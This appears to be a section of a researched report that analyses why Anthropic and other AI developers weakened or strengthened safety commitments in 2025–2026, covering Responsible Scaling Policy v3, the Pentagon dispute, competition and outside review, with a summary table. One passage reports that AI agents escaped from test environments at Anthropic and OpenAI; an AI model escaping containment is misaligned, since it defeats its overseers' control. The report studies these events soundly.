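Anthropic had presented its old policy as a promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. As GovAI explains, the old policy started with demanding safeguards, which Anthropic might lower if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. The new policy starts with less demanding safeguards, and Anthropic will add stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic now only recommends protecting model weights from theft by governments, as an industry-wide standard. It did not lower any safeguard already in place.

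Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement of version 3.0 (2026). Tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the thresholds had not persuaded others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company acting alone could hardly meet the requirements for the most capable models.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models against government hackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or limiting it almost as severely. He also thought that some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity. The pledge also made honest assessment harder, because staff knew that declaring a model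 dangerous could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it wasn't, although he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision.

#### Did the Pentagon cause the change?

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the new policy to the Pentagon's campaign and stressed that both stories broke on the same day. A CNN report carried by KRDO quoted an unnamed source as saying the policy and the campaign were unrelated.

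The source is probably right that the ultimatum did not cause the policy change. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum and months before Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract. He also says he showed private previews of the policy and received many questions about it. Anthropic published its first full risk report and a detailed safety roadmap at the same time as the policy, and it could hardly have prepared those in a few hours. Its procedure for changing the policy also required the board's approval.

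Karnofsky has a stake in this account because he is defending his own work and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. But people who saw the previews could contradict him if his dates were wrong, and nobody appears to have done so.

Weakening the scaling policy also didn't give Hegseth what he had demanded. He wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the scaling policy doesn't govern. Two days later the company refused to drop them.

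Officials may still have influenced the decision gradually. Anthropic had hoped that governments would eventually require every developer to adopt strong safeguards, and in its announcement it partly blames the anti-regulatory climate for the failure of that plan. Karnofsky plays this down, saying that the poor prospects for regulation were already known and that the company changed the policy mainly to correct design flaws. Both accounts could be true if the political climate made the old policy unworkable and Karnofsky's criticisms determined when and how the company replaced it. The Pentagon dispute could also have affected the release date, but there is no evidence that it did.

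#### Investors, customers and competitors

Anthropic announced its $30 billion fundraising less than two weeks before the new policy. Investors had reason to dislike a promise that might stop the company from training models for years. But there is no report that any of them asked Anthropic to drop it, and the company had already secured their money. Anthropic may have privately assured them that it would drop the promise, and only board papers or correspondence with investors could rule that out.

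Customer pressure is a less likely cause. Customers complained mostly about classifiers that blocked harmless requests, and Anthropic promised to keep those classifiers. If Anthropic had wanted to satisfy them, it would have loosened the classifiers rather than a promise about future models.

Competition is the best-supported explanation. A week before the change, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reported that Amodei admitted to struggling to balance safety with commercial pressure. Anthropic had also begun to make its promise depend on what rivals did well before the Pentagon dispute. According to GovAI, the original 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed it to lower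 its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

In April 2025, OpenAI made a similar change without facing such a threat. It said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both companies had made their promises depend on what rivals did before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, so the threat isn't needed to explain why a company would do this.

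Competition is harder to separate from a change of mind, because Karnofsky changed his mind partly about how competitors would behave. Some of his objections, such as the pressure to declare models safe, would apply even to a company without rivals. But Anthropic's policy still provides for a delay when the company has a significant lead, which suggests that competition was essential to the decision. If Anthropic had simply decided that promises to pause were a bad idea, it would have had no reason to keep that one.

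The blogger thezvi gives a less generous version of the internal explanation in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complaining that the company changed some requirements when they were inconvenient. In May 2025, for example, about a week before it activated stronger security for a new model, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that this security had to stop. Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such people, and he considers stopping them an unrealistic goal in the time available. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can fail to notice that a requirement is unrealistic until the deadline arrives.

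#### Was the pledge ever binding?

Karnofsky argues that the policy always allowed for revision and that a voluntary pause was never its main purpose. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise, but asked for specific examples of who had promised what.

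The critics are right that an ordinary reader would have taken the old wording as a promise. GovAI's researchers also saw the loss of trust as a real harm, but concluded that admitting the pledge's limits was better than keeping a pledge Anthropic wouldn't follow. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, Anthropic gave up less protection than the old wording suggests, but it had also been getting credit for a promise it probably wouldn't have kept.

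### Promises that companies kept or strengthened

Companies sometimes keep a limit despite serious pressure. Eadicicco and Goldman compare Anthropic's situation with Apple's in 2016, when a court ordered Apple to help investigators get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused because it would have had to create a way around its own security. The government dropped the case after finding another way in, much as the Pentagon later found other AI suppliers. Apple now advertises its protection of customers' privacy, so the limit that angered officials ended up helping its business. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms may also end up helping its business, though its losses so far are probably larger than Apple's were.

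Anthropic's reversal over the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of outside pressure strengthening a commitment. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes the change to the backlash. Anthropic acted quickly and admitted a mistake, which makes another explanation unlikely.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to submit its risk reports to outside reviewers only in narrow circumstances, and GovAI complained that the company would be "grading its own homework". Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026) reports that on 29 April the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request such reviews. Criticism may have sped up this change, but Anthropic was already moving towards more outside review. On the day of version 3.0, Karnofsky wrote that the threshold for review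 should ideally be lower and that a later version might change it. He also said that a review of the current report was already under way.

The same history makes it hard to explain why Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access in September. That summer, AI agents had escaped from test environments at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun its inquiry. These events gave Anthropic a strong reason to let outsiders check its work. But it had been running trials of external review since at least February, and Amodei wanted other companies to copy the practice. A comparison with developers that had no such incidents would help, but the Future of Life Institute's July index can't provide one because it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before most of these events.

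The training delay Anthropic announced in November is even harder to attribute to pressure, because Amodei was calling for a slower pace before Levine wrote to him. The decision shows that a company can delay training without a binding pledge to do so. But the delay lasts six weeks, whereas the pause Karnofsky feared might have lasted years.

Law probably explains some of the other improvements. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Several of these frameworks still lack measurable thresholds or independent audits. Legal deadlines don't guarantee results. Mistral, a European company, came last in the index, and the institute was still urging it to publish a full framework.

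These improvements mostly concern what companies disclose and who checks it. The promises they weakened would have kept them out of a market or stopped them from training a model, which costs far more. This is another reason to think that companies weakened those promises in large part for commercial reasons.

The table gives the most likely cause of each outcome. The confidence ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

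| Commitment | Pressure at the time | Outcome | Most likely cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on military use, January 2024 | Government interest in buying, but no known threat | OpenAI dropped the ban and kept its rule against weapons | Demand from government customers | Moderate |
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, February 2025 | A new administration and rivals' defence work | Google withdrew the pledge | Competition for government business | Low to moderate |
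| Anthropic's pledge to pause, February 2026 | Pentagon ultimatum about other limits | Anthropic made delays depend on its lead over rivals | Competition, with a change of mind about rigid promises | Moderate; high that the ultimatum didn't start the change |
| Anthropic's two limits on military use, 2026 | Ultimatum, cancelled business and exclusion | Anthropic kept both limits | Conviction, commercial interest or both | Low |
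| OpenAI's Pentagon terms on surveillance, March 2026 | Boycott, employees' objections and press criticism | OpenAI added restrictions | Public and internal criticism | High for criticism overall; low for any one group |
| The Trust's power to request outside review, April 2026 | Criticism of version 3.0 | Anthropic expanded outside review | Existing plans, perhaps hurried by criticism | Low to moderate |
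| Notice of limits in Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Researchers' and developers' protests | Anthropic made the limits visible | The protests | High |
| Fuller safety frameworks at five companies, by mid-2026 | Legal deadlines | The companies published more detail | The new laws | Moderate |
| Permanent access for outside evaluators, September 2026 | Safety incidents and a federal inquiry | Anthropic granted access | Existing plans and the incidents | Low |
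| Anthropic's six-week training delay, November 2026 | Investors' letters and public calls for caution | Anthropic postponed training | The company's own judgement | Low to moderate |
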